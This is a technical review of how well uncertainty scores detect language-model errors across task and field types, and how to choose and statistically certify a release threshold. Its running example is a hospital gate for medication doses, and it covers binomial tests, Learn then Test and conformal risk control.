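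Larger models usually make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers with as much certainty as the 9B version, and sometimes slightly more. In trivia results from Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy missed a larger share of errors with the 70B Llama model than with the 8B one.

Instruction tuning seems to make wrong answers with low uncertainty more common. For the original Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Most organisations use instruction-tuned models.

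Kim and colleagues argue that as models get better at expressing uncertainty, their remaining errors will mostly be confident ones. If so, the lowest error rate an uncertainty gate can achieve will fall more slowly than the model's own error rate. For example, if the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the share of errors that are confident rises from 20% to 60%, confident errors fall only from 1% to 0.6% of all outputs.

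These findings come from models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, except for the 70B Llama model, so the exact rates can't be carried over to the largest commercial systems. A team can measure the rate for its own model by having experts check a random sample of the outputs with the lowest uncertainty scores. A review queue sorted by uncertainty would leave these outputs until last.

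## How accuracy changes with the type of question

One form can ask a model to copy a patient's name, recall the usual dose of a drug and calculate an amount from the patient's weight. The base error rate, which is how often the model is wrong, can change from field to field. So can the AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The residual error rate is the share of wrong answers among those the gate releases. It can also vary by field, because it depends on the base error rate, the AUROC and the threshold.

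### Eight tasks compared

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) computed the same scores for open models on eight datasets. On three (CoNLL, Few-NERD and WNUT-17), the models had to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. On two they answered short factual questions, on two they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and on one they produced JSON records. Token margin is the gap between the model's two most probable tokens. The last four columns give AUROCs averaged over the models.

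| Task | Base error | Token margin | Likelihood | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 36% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Few-NERD | 54% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| WNUT-17 | 48% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | 44% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Multiple choice, science | 52% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
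| Multiple choice, humanities | 33% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| JSON extraction | 3% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

For names and JSON, the base error is the average of 1 minus F1, so an output with some wrong items counts as partly wrong. The base errors come from five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the differences between tasks remain. A 72-billion-parameter model was wrong on 17% of the humanities questions and 70% of Natural Questions.

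Self-consistency separates wrong answers from correct ones about equally well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but the models are wrong almost twice as often on Natural Questions. If the detector flagged 50% of wrong answers and 10% of correct answers on both datasets, about 30% of the unflagged answers would be wrong on TriviaQA and about 70% on Natural Questions.

The best score also changes with the task. Token margin is the best of the four on JSON and close to guessing on CoNLL, where self-consistency does much better. This may be because a list of names can be wrong by leaving one out, and a missing name has no tokens to score. Self-consistency can still detect the omission if other samples include the name, because that lowers the agreement. Kotte did not test this, but the same problem could affect forms, where a field left empty by mistake has no value to score.

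The semantic entropy figures near 0.5 are weak evidence about semantic entropy as Farquhar and colleagues designed it. Kotte grouped two samples together only if they matched exactly, so ten different wordings of one correct answer get the same high entropy as ten conflicting answers, which pushes the AUROC towards 0.5. Self-consistency also relies on repeated answers and reached 0.82 on TriviaQA, so the samples probably contained a signal that the grouping lost.

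Kotte gives the same explanation but did not test it by regrouping the answers. The explanation is also less convincing for multiple choice, because a bare letter should match exactly. In *Anchor and Check*, exact match on normalised short answers worked slightly better than entailment. Extra text around the answers may therefore have caused part of the problem.

Averages over models can hide large differences. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) reports that perplexity on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.75 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but 0.51 with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Obeso and colleagues got 0.90 with a Llama model of the same size, but on trivia questions filtered to exclude doubtful cases. The choice of model and questions can change the AUROC as much as the type of task does, so comparisons between tasks are safest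 within a single study.

### One threshold for two types

Suppose a hospital's gate releases 1,000 doses. The model copied 900 of them from prescriptions, and 1% of those are wrong. It calculated the other 100 from patients' weights, and 20% of those are wrong.

| | Released | Wrong | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied doses | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Calculated doses | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All doses | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

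The gate meets a target of 3%, although one in five of the calculated doses is wrong.

This can happen even if the detector works equally well on both types. With the earlier recall of 70% and false positive rate of 10%, these residual error rates would result from base error rates of about 3% for copied doses and 43% for calculated ones. To reduce the residual error rate for calculated doses to 3% at the same false positive rate, the detector would need a recall of 96%.

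A random check of the released doses could easily miss the high error rate among calculated doses. A sample of 100 would include about ten calculated doses, two of them wrong, and about one wrong copied dose. Those three errors would match the rate the hospital expected. If a pharmacist instead checked 100 calculated doses, about 20 would be wrong. The hospital should therefore measure the residual error rate separately for each type of field.

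A model's confidence may be a poor guide to how often it is wrong. In Kotte's tests, average confidence stayed between 74% and 97% while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and the models tended to be most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Stronger models' error rates also vary by task, as GPT-5's did in Goh and Mueller's tests.

### Names, numbers and dates

Yeh and colleagues found that 36% of numbers in HalluEntity's ChatGPT-written biographies were part of a hallucinated entity, along with 34% of common nouns, 31% of proper nouns and 12% of prepositions. The rate was over 30% for many types of named entity but only 13% for names of people, probably because ChatGPT could copy the subject's name from the prompt.

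The type of word may also explain some of the rise in hallucinations from the start of a sentence to its end. A biographical sentence often starts with "he" or the person's name and ends with a place or a date. Yeh and colleagues report results for word type and position separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much each contributes.

A shared threshold also worked differently on different types of word. Focus, which counts only keywords, missed few wrong named entities at the threshold that gave it the best F1, but it flagged many correct ones. On other words, it missed many errors and flagged few correct words. SAR had the fewest false alarms and the most misses on most types. These results are less relevant to a gate than the error rates, because other models computed the scores from ChatGPT's text.

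In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) studied altered numbers and names in answers about US company filings. They had a language model write nine kinds of false answers, confirmed in a separate step that the answers were false, and then asked a language model to detect them. The table gives six of the nine kinds.

| Kind of error | False answers | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 452 | 5.3% |
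| Number | 400 | 6.8% |
| Date or period | 441 | 11.1% |
| Name or other entity | 357 | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% |

The detector missed altered names more than twice as often as altered numbers. Both were usually small changes to an otherwise correct answer. For several kinds of error, the detector missed more answers when the error was larger. That is encouraging for short copied fields, where a wrong value may differ from the right one by one digit or word.

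However, the detector was a checking model, so the study provides no evidence about uncertainty scores. The errors were also planted, and a model's own mistakes may be harder or easier to find. About 89% of the answers were false, so a detector that flagged everything would have been more accurate than this one, which scored 80.2%. The date figure is doubtful because another table in the same paper lists the original detector's accuracy on date errors as 100%. A revised prompt raised overall accuracy to 95.6%, but its instructions also refer to the correct answer, which a gate would not have.

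Accuracy also varied from question to question. Chen and colleagues reused 454 questions across the nine kinds of error. The detector caught every false answer to 80 of these questions and none of the false answers to four others. Neither question length nor source text length explained the misses.

### Medicine, history and mathematics

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that biomedical errors were the easiest to detect with probes that use fewer than ten of a model's neurons. With Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.97 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on Natural Questions. The AUROCs were slightly lower with MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model (0.96, 0.74 and 0.61), so medical training did not make errors on medical questions easier to detect.

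Phillips and colleagues found the reverse for semantic entropy, which ranked errors better on TriviaQA than on BioASQ. Both studies tested Gemma 3 4B, which was one of four models in Phillips and colleagues' study. The two studies selected and labelled their questions differently, but together they give no reason to expect errors in medicine to be generally easier to detect than errors in trivia.

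In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested detection on multiplication, the years of historical events, and counts of how often a word appears in a sequence. They wrote the answers themselves and changed the numbers in some to make them wrong. They had Llama 3.1 8B read the text and computed three statistics from its hidden states and attention weights. For the largest errors, the best AUROC was 0.92 for multiplication, 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting. When they combined the three types of question, the AUROCs fell to between 0.56 and 0.60.

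The drop occurs because each subject has its own typical score. If right answers score 1 in mathematics and 5 in history, and wrong answers score 2 and 6, the ranking within each subject is perfect. But if all four groups are the same size, the combined AUROC is only 0.75, because every wrong answer in mathematics scores lower than every right answer in history. A threshold of 3 would release all the mathematics answers and hold all the history answers.

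To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer with altered versions of itself. They changed the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 and computed

adjusted score = (score of the answer − mean score of the altered versions) / standard deviation of those scores.

For the smallest errors, this raised the combined AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.96 for two of the statistics and 0.89 for the third. The method would need different alternatives for doses, since a mistaken 500 mg is more likely to be 250 mg or 50 mg than 499 mg. It also has not yet shown the same gain on errors that a model makes itself. The researchers created the wrong answers by adding a number to the right one, so some of the altered versions may have restored the correct answer. They also reported the best layer for each statistic, which makes the results look better than if they had chosen the layer in advance.

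### Results that rest on a few errors

Cherif reports an AUROC of 0.932 for self-consistency on commonsense questions, the highest for any subject in the study. Only five of the 200 answers were wrong, so each error carries a fifth of the weight in the AUROC. Moving one error from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the figure by 0.2.

Those five errors apparently all came from one model. AUROC is undefined when a model makes no mistakes, as happened in 18 of the study's 72 combinations of method, model and subject. With six methods, that means three of the four models made no commonsense errors. The fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B, had an AUROC of 0.778 on its own 50 answers. The higher figure seems to come from adding 150 correct answers by the other models, so part of it may measure how well the score distinguishes SmolLM2 from the rest.

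Too few right answers cause the same problem. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.915, for self-consistency with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the questions designed to elicit misconceptions. The models were wrong on 93% of these questions, which leaves an average of three or four right answers per model. A table of AUROCs by question type should therefore include the number of right and wrong answers used to calculate each one.

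### Hard questions and wrong answers

A detector can get a good AUROC by recognising hard questions, even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and computed a pooled AUROC, which compares every wrong answer with every right answer in the dataset, and a within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question.

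Suppose a model answers a hard question ten times and gets nine answers wrong, then answers an easy question ten times and gets one wrong. The detector gives every answer to the hard question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the easy one 0.1. There are 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer:

- In 81 pairs, the wrong answer is to the hard question and the right one to the easy question, so the detector ranks them correctly.
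- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so they tie and count as half.
- In the last pair, the wrong answer is to the easy question and the right one to the hard question, so the ranking is backwards.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, while the within-question AUROC is 0.50.

Sharma and colleagues computed both measures for their own detector, LOTUS, and for an earlier one called HARP. Both are trained on hidden states.

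| Detector and model | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within question | TyDiQA, pooled | TyDiQA, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| HARP, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LOTUS, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| LOTUS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, both detectors did worse when comparing answers to the same question, and HARP's score fell by at least 0.10. On TyDiQA, scores barely fell. TyDiQA supplies a passage containing the answer, so detectors may depend less on question difficulty when the model can copy from a source, but two datasets are too few to establish this. The within-question scores are also less precise because they use only questions with both right and wrong answers. HARP's result with Llama had a standard deviation of 0.08 over five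 runs.

Semantic entropy gives one score to all the answers to a question, so its within-question AUROC is always 0.50. It can still be useful in a gate, because holding answers to hard questions removes many errors. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would hold nine of the ten wrong answers and release the tenth, a slip on an easy question.

This is a particular concern for forms, which contain the same questions for every patient. If a detector has only learned that dose fields are riskier than name fields, its AUROC over the whole form can be high even though it gives every dose about the same score. A hospital should compute the AUROC separately for each field.

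Some study designs make the within-question comparison impossible. Cavus and colleagues used only questions that the model got right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten, so no question had both right and wrong answers. Their 0.97 on BioASQ could therefore come from recognising hard questions, wrong answers or both. Obeso and colleagues filtered their trivia questions in a similar way.

### Why the types differ

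Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, tested whether models make more errors on rare facts, which they see less often in training. They asked open models, in nine languages, about award-winning papers on language processing, and used citation counts to measure how well known each paper was. Citation counts did not differ significantly between hallucinated and other answers in any language.

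This result is weak evidence against the explanation, because all the papers had won awards, so truly obscure ones were missing, and a detail in a famous paper can still be rare in the training data. The test also doesn't show whether uncertainty scores rank errors better or worse when the facts are rare.

The number of possible answers is another possible cause. Sinha and colleagues found a significant link between the type of question and the error rate. Answers were wrong in 92 of 121 cases (76%) when the question asked for a quantity, and in 14 of 40 (35%) when it asked the model to confirm or deny something. A guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question but nearly always wrong when the answer is a number. However, the two groups also differed in other ways, and a language model sorted the questions into types, so the link doesn't prove that the number of possible answers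 is the cause.

The number of possible answers could also affect the scores. If a question has many acceptable answers, correct samples may disagree and raise a false alarm. If it has only a few possible answers, wrong samples are more likely to agree by chance. The second effect would fit Kotte's results, where self-consistency did worst on multiple choice. Neither Kotte nor Sinha and colleagues tested it by varying the number of options for the same question.

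There is some evidence that error rates depend on whether a model has to remember, copy or calculate the answer. The models that Farquhar and colleagues tested made few mistakes on the same trivia questions when given the source passages, so having a text to copy from evidently prevented many errors. Kotte's low error rate on JSON extraction fits this, but that task differs from the trivia questions in many other ways.

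For ranking, the explanation is largely untested. Multiplication and counting are both forms of derivation, but Yeats and colleagues measured very different AUROCs for them, so "calculation" may be too broad a category to predict how well a score will work. A direct test would have a model fill in the same field three ways: from memory, from a document that states the value, and from a document that gives only the numbers needed to calculate it. The correct value would be the same each time, so any change in AUROC would be due to the kind of work.

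## Choosing a threshold and showing what it guarantees

The threshold determines which doses reach patients without human review, so a hospital should be able to explain why it chose that threshold and what error rate it can guarantee. Developers usually choose a threshold for one of four reasons.

| Ground | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on labelled examples | A balance of precision and recall | The residual error rate and the cost of errors |
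| Relative cost of errors and reviews | The highest chance of error a released output may have | The number of outputs held |
| Target residual error rate | The share of released outputs that are wrong | The number of outputs held |
| Target recall or false positive rate | The share of wrong outputs caught, or of right outputs held | The residual error rate |

### Why the best F1 is a poor guide

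F1 is useful for comparing detectors, but it ignores what errors and reviews cost. An equivalent formula is

F1 = 2 × wrong outputs flagged / (outputs flagged + wrong outputs).

The detector flags 130 of the hospital's 1,000 doses, including 35 of the 50 wrong ones, for an F1 of 70/180, or 0.39. Suppose another threshold flags only 40 doses, 20 of them wrong. F1 rises to 40/90, or 0.44, but the gate now releases 30 wrong doses instead of 15.

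The threshold with the best F1 also depends on the base error rate. A threshold tuned on biographies in which 15% of the entities are wrong may not suit forms in which 2% are wrong. As with HalluEntity, results look too good when measured on the same examples used to choose the threshold.

### What a review and an error cost

Suppose a pharmacist's review costs $5, an error that reaches a patient costs $5,000, and a review always corrects the error. Let p be the chance that a particular dose is wrong. Holding the dose costs $5 either way, while releasing it costs 5,000p on average. The hospital should therefore release it only if

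5,000p < 5, or p < 1/1,000.

In general, the limit is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a released error. If reviewers catch only a share q of the errors they see, a review is worth less and the limit rises to

p < review cost / (q × error cost).

With q = 0.8, the limit is 1 in 800. The limit also varies by field, because a wrong appointment time usually does less harm than a wrong dose.

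C. K. Chow described the best rule of this kind in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It rejects a case when the probability of error exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule rejects fewer cases for the same error rate.

The limit applies to each dose separately. Kotte uses the same ratio of costs as a target for the average error rate of released outputs, which is more lenient. Suppose 800 doses each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong and 100 each have a 0.82% chance. The average is 0.1%, so a gate with that target can release all 900. The expected cost of errors is then $4,500, the same as the cost of reviewing every dose. Applying the limit to each dose releases only the 800 safer ones and has an expected cost of $900, with $400 for errors and $500 for reviewing the other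 100.

The cost rule needs a calibrated score because p has to be a real probability, which a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, for example, is not. A team can convert scores into probabilities by grouping labelled outputs with similar scores and calculating the error rate in each group, but measuring a rate near 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of labels per group.

A score can also look calibrated on average and still be too inaccurate for this purpose. On JSON extraction, Kotte's models had an average confidence of 96.7% and an average error of 3.3%, so confidence matched accuracy on average. But within groups of outputs with similar confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.8 percentage points, or 48 times the hospital's limit of 0.1%.

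A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to release. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a model that is wrong 10% of the time and equally confident in every answer. If that confidence is 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but a gate can only release every answer or none. Mohandas assumes that the gate releases them all and concludes that calibration alone doesn't control risk. The cost rule would instead hold them all, which prevents the errors but leaves all the work to the pharmacist.

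### How many labels a claim needs

If the hospital sets a target residual error rate, it doesn't need a calibrated score, because it can count the errors directly. It fixes a threshold, collects doses the gate would release, and asks pharmacists to check them.

If the true residual error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n released doses is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 230, this is 9.9%. A gate with an error rate of 1% or more would release 230 doses without an error less than 10% of the time, so if we find no errors in 230 released doses, we can claim with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This is an exact binomial test, and it can allow some errors if the sample is larger.

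| Errors found | Released doses needed for "below 1%" | For "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | about 2,300 |
| 1 | 388 | about 3,900 |
| 2 | 531 | about 5,300 |

A gate whose true residual error rate is below the claimed 1% limit can still fail a test that allows no errors. At a true rate of 0.5%, it has only a 32% chance of getting through 230 doses without an error. Even at 0.1%, it fails about one time in five. A hospital should therefore plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors, and choose the sample size in advance.

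Only released doses count towards these totals, so pharmacists don't have to label the held ones. But the doses must be independent and randomly sampled from those the gate handles in real use. Ten doses from one patient's form may all be wrong for the same reason, so ten doses from each of 23 forms provide less evidence than one dose from each of 230 forms.

The labels also have to be accurate. The language model that labelled entities for Obeso and colleagues found about 81% of planted errors. If a labeller catches errors at that rate, finding none in 230 doses supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.24%.

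Choosing a threshold just because its observed error rate meets the target leaves no margin for chance. Phillips and colleagues did this when they took the loosest threshold at which the error rate among answered calibration questions was no higher than the target. If one of 100 released answers is wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but at 90% confidence the true rate could be as high as 3.8%.

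The number of labels also depends on the statistical test. Kotte's simplest test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the true error rate:

upper limit = observed rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Here δ is the permitted chance of a false claim (0.1 for 90% confidence), and n is the number of released examples. If there are no errors, lowering this limit to 1% takes about 15,000 examples. The table applies the same calculation to other tests.

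| Test | Error-free released examples for "below 1%" | For "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 230 | about 2,300 |
| Betting | 463 | about 4,600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 700 | about 7,000 |
| Hoeffding | about 15,000 | about 1.5 million |

Hoeffding's limit is so loose because it assumes that the losses vary as much as possible, whereas the Bernstein test uses the variation in the data. The betting test starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next output's loss will be below the target. It certifies the threshold if the stake reaches 10, which would happen at most 10% of the time if the target were not being met.

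The exact binomial test requires every output to be scored as right or wrong. Kotte gave JSON records partial credit for each correct field, and therefore needed the other tests. A hospital that checks one dose at a time can use the exact test, and so needs far fewer labels.

### Trying many thresholds on the same data

These numbers hold only if the hospital chooses its threshold before seeing the labels. Suppose it tests two thresholds, a strict one that releases 230 of the labelled doses and a looser one that releases 388, and the true residual error rate is 1% at both, so the claim "below 1%" is false. The strict threshold passes if its 230 doses contain no errors, which happens 9.9% of the time. The looser one passes with at most one error in 388, which happens 10.0% of the time. But the chance that at least one of them passes is 14.6%, so the real confidence is only about 85%, and testing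 more thresholds can lower it further.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to fix this. The simpler is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% by the number of thresholds. With 200 thresholds, each must pass at the 0.05% level, and showing an error rate below 1% takes 757 error-free doses instead of 230.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids that penalty:

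1. Before looking at the labels, list the thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Test the strictest at the full 10% level.
3. If it passes, test the next one in the same way.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The procedure has at most a 10% chance of approving any threshold whose true error rate is too high. To approve any of them, it must approve the first one on the list, and that happens at most 10% of the time.

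If the procedure starts at the strictest threshold and that threshold releases only 20 labelled doses, it stops at once, because 20 doses can't support a 1% claim even with no errors. The hospital should start at the strictest threshold that releases at least 230 labelled doses, which it can find from the scores alone. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points if the hospital divides the 10% among them.

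Kotte's paper gives a rough idea of how often an unrestricted search can choose thresholds that exceed their target. An earlier version of the software searched all the thresholds without a fixed order. In an appendix table labelled as coming from the original run, 29 of the 74 thresholds that released any outputs exceeded their target on the test data. With the corrected procedure and five random splits of the data, the betting test had one such failure among 409 certified cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier software had other faults, the table includes only the best score for each dataset, and some of its thresholds released only one or two test outputs.

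### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels but makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any bounded loss that never rises as a rule becomes stricter. For a gate, a suitable loss is 1 if an output is both wrong and released, and 0 otherwise. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a target α for the average loss.
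2. Label n outputs and compute their average loss, R, at each threshold.
3. Add one imaginary output with the worst possible loss, B. The average becomes (nR + B) / (n + 1).
4. Use the loosest threshold at which this average is at most α. If there is none, hold everything.

For the gate, B is 1. With 1,000 labelled doses and a target of 1%, the number of wrong doses released plus 1 can be at most 10.01, so the hospital uses the loosest threshold that releases at most nine wrong doses. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled doses, even if no wrong ones are released.

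The proof starts with someone who knows the labels of all 1,000 doses and the next one. This person picks the loosest threshold at which the average loss over the 1,001 doses is at most 1%. If the order of the doses carries no information, the next dose is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss is also at most 1%. The hospital doesn't know the next label, so it assumes the worst. The threshold it picks is therefore at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

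This limits the share of all doses that are both wrong and released, which is smaller than the residual error rate. If the gate releases half the doses, a loss of 1% means 2% of the released doses are wrong. The method can't control the residual error rate directly, because that rate can rise as the gate becomes stricter, for example if the gate holds 100 more correct doses and no additional wrong ones.

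Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, the method can miss its target by almost any amount. They suggest replacing each loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold, but this is useful only if the loss nearly always falls anyway. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that one extra example has little effect on the result. The method can therefore cover losses that sometimes rise, if a team can show that its procedure is stable.

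The guarantee also holds only on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Suppose many hospitals each label 1,000 doses and apply the nine-error rule, using a score with no ties. Their average loss will be at most 1%, but about 46% of them will have a true loss above 1%.

The original experiments also show this spread. In one, Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned a program that outlines gut polyps in images to miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. A hospital has only one calibration set, so a guarantee that holds with 90% confidence is more useful to it than one that holds on average. Kotte calls his procedure conformal risk control, but it uses the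 fixed-order tests described above and provides this stronger guarantee.

### The smallest share a gate must hold

Some targets require holding many outputs, however good the detector is. Let π be the base error rate, α the target residual error rate and h the share of outputs held. At most, every held output is wrong, so held outputs account for errors equal to at most h of the total. Released outputs may add at most α(1 − h). Together they must cover all the errors:

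π ≤ h + α(1 − h), so h ≥ (π − α) / (1 − α).

In Kotte's example, a 72-billion-parameter model has a base error rate of 24% on finding names in news text. To reach a target error rate of 10% among the released outputs, the gate must hold back at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of all outputs. A perfect detector would hold back exactly that share, all of it wrong, and the released 84.4% would still include 8.4 percentage points of errors. Only a more accurate model or a looser target can lower this minimum, not a better score or more labels.

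For the hospital, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% means holding at least 4.9% of the doses. The realistic figure is much higher, since its detector holds 13% and still leaves a residual error rate of 1.7%. Kotte gives two reasons for the excess over the minimum: the score ranks some right outputs as riskier than wrong ones, and some errors are spread thinly over outputs that are only partly wrong.

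The minimum applies to a system that can only release an output or hold it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replace doubtful claims in long texts with vaguer ones, such as a year instead of a full date. This could work for a date of birth on a form, but not for a dose that a nurse has to give. The paper also proposes a procedure for choosing the confidence threshold to meet a target error rate with high probability.

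### What Kotte was able to certify

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate (5%, 10%, 15% or 20%), with 90% confidence. The Hoeffding test certified 51 combinations, Bernstein 72 and betting 80 (11%). A tighter test from *Learn then Test*, reported in an appendix, certified 94.

Success depended mostly on the task. The table shows results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models at a 10% target. The base error rates come from the original run.

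| Task | Base error, 3B model | Minimum held | Base error, 72B model | Minimum held | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news (CoNLL) | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% | No |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% | No |
| Natural Questions | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% | No |
| Multiple choice, science | 53% | 47.8% | 28% | 20.0% | No |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% | No |
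| JSON extraction | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes |

JSON extraction passed easily, usually without the gate holding back any outputs. The certificate therefore shows that the models were accurate enough on their own, but it is little evidence of whether the uncertainty scores could find errors. Kotte also warns that the JSON task's regular templates may have made it easier. No configuration passed on Natural Questions, even at 20%.

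When Kotte raised the error target to 40%, the best test certified 28% of configurations for finding names, 13% for open questions and 19% for multiple choice. A gate that allows up to 40% errors might help sort a review queue, but it isn't reliable enough to release answers unchecked.

More labels would probably have made little difference. Increasing the calibration set from 55% to 70% of the data raised the share of configurations that the betting test certified from 11.4% to 11.9%. Combining several scores certified no configurations beyond those already certified with a single score.

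However, the order of testing may have prevented some certificates. Kotte starts at the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration outputs. With 20 outputs and no errors, the Hoeffding test can show only that the error rate is below 27%. For a 10% target, the test requires 150 error-free outputs at the first threshold, so a score with finely graded values can fail immediately even if a looser threshold would have passed.

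This preprint is by a single independent researcher and tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models have lower base error rates and should pass more often. But the strictest target tested was 5%, so even the successful cases don't show that a 0.1% target can be guaranteed.

### Guaranteeing recall or false alarms instead

A hospital with too few reviewers may want to limit false alarms. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, do this with a calibration set made up only of questions the model answers correctly. For a new question, they compute

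p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

If 49 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.05. A detector that uses only this score and allows a 10% false positive rate would flag the question. The method can combine several scores by requiring a smaller p-value from each. If the calibration set is large enough, the false positive rate stays within its limit with high probability, and the required size doesn't depend on the model or the subject.

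Right answers are plentiful, so this calibration set is easy to collect. But the guarantee does not limit how many errors the detector misses. A detector that flags 10% of all doses at random would satisfy it without lowering the hospital's 5% error rate.

The labels in this study would also be unsafe for doses. The researchers accepted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, met a cut-off of 0.3. "250 mg" shares one of its two words with "500 mg" and scores 0.5, so it would count as correct.

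Guaranteeing recall directly limits missed errors. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal risk control to the recall of hallucination detectors on short questions. This requires enough wrong answers in the calibration set. The hospital needs a recall of 98.3% to cut its error rate from 5% to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 10%. To support that recall with 90% confidence, its detector would have to catch all 135 wrong doses in a sample. Finding that many wrong doses means checking about 2,700 doses at a base error rate of 5%, or about 27,000 at 0.5%.

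By contrast, supporting "below 0.1%" takes about 2,300 released doses at any base error rate. The hospital also can't use a recall guarantee to determine the residual error rate unless it knows how often the model is wrong.

### One guarantee for many types of question

A guarantee for a whole form can hold even when one field is often wrong. For example, the gate met its 3% error target although one in five calculated doses was wrong. Having 90% confidence or a larger mixed sample doesn't fix this, because the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all released fields. If the mix of fields changes, that average can also exceed the target.

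Setting a separate threshold for each field type protects every type but requires more labeled examples. A form with ten field types needs 230 error-free released examples of each type to support "below 1%" for each. If the hospital wants 90% confidence that all ten claims are true together, it can test each at the 1% level. That takes 459 examples per type, or 4,590 in total. For "below 0.1%", the total is about 46,000. Rare fields are the hardest, because a field that appears on one form in 50 takes at least 11,500 forms to provide 230 examples.

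A hospital can label fewer outputs by grouping similar fields, as long as it chooses the groups before looking at the errors. Copied doses and calculated doses shouldn't share a group merely because both are doses. If a group fails at every threshold, the hospital should hold all of that group's outputs.

Separate thresholds can also compensate for poor calibration. When the probabilities are correct and the costs are equal, Chow's rule applies the same threshold to every class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold is no longer best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different one for each class. Separate thresholds did better in its tests on remote-sensing images from several sensors. The same reasoning applies to a model that is overconfident about values it calculates but not about values it copies.

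As a compromise, Wang and colleagues train a classifier to estimate which subject area a question belongs to, and give calibration examples from the likely areas more weight when setting the threshold for that question. In their tests, recall stayed close to the target as the mix of subjects changed, while recall with a single fixed threshold varied widely. The guarantee depends on how accurate the classifier's estimates are, and each subject still needs its own labelled examples.

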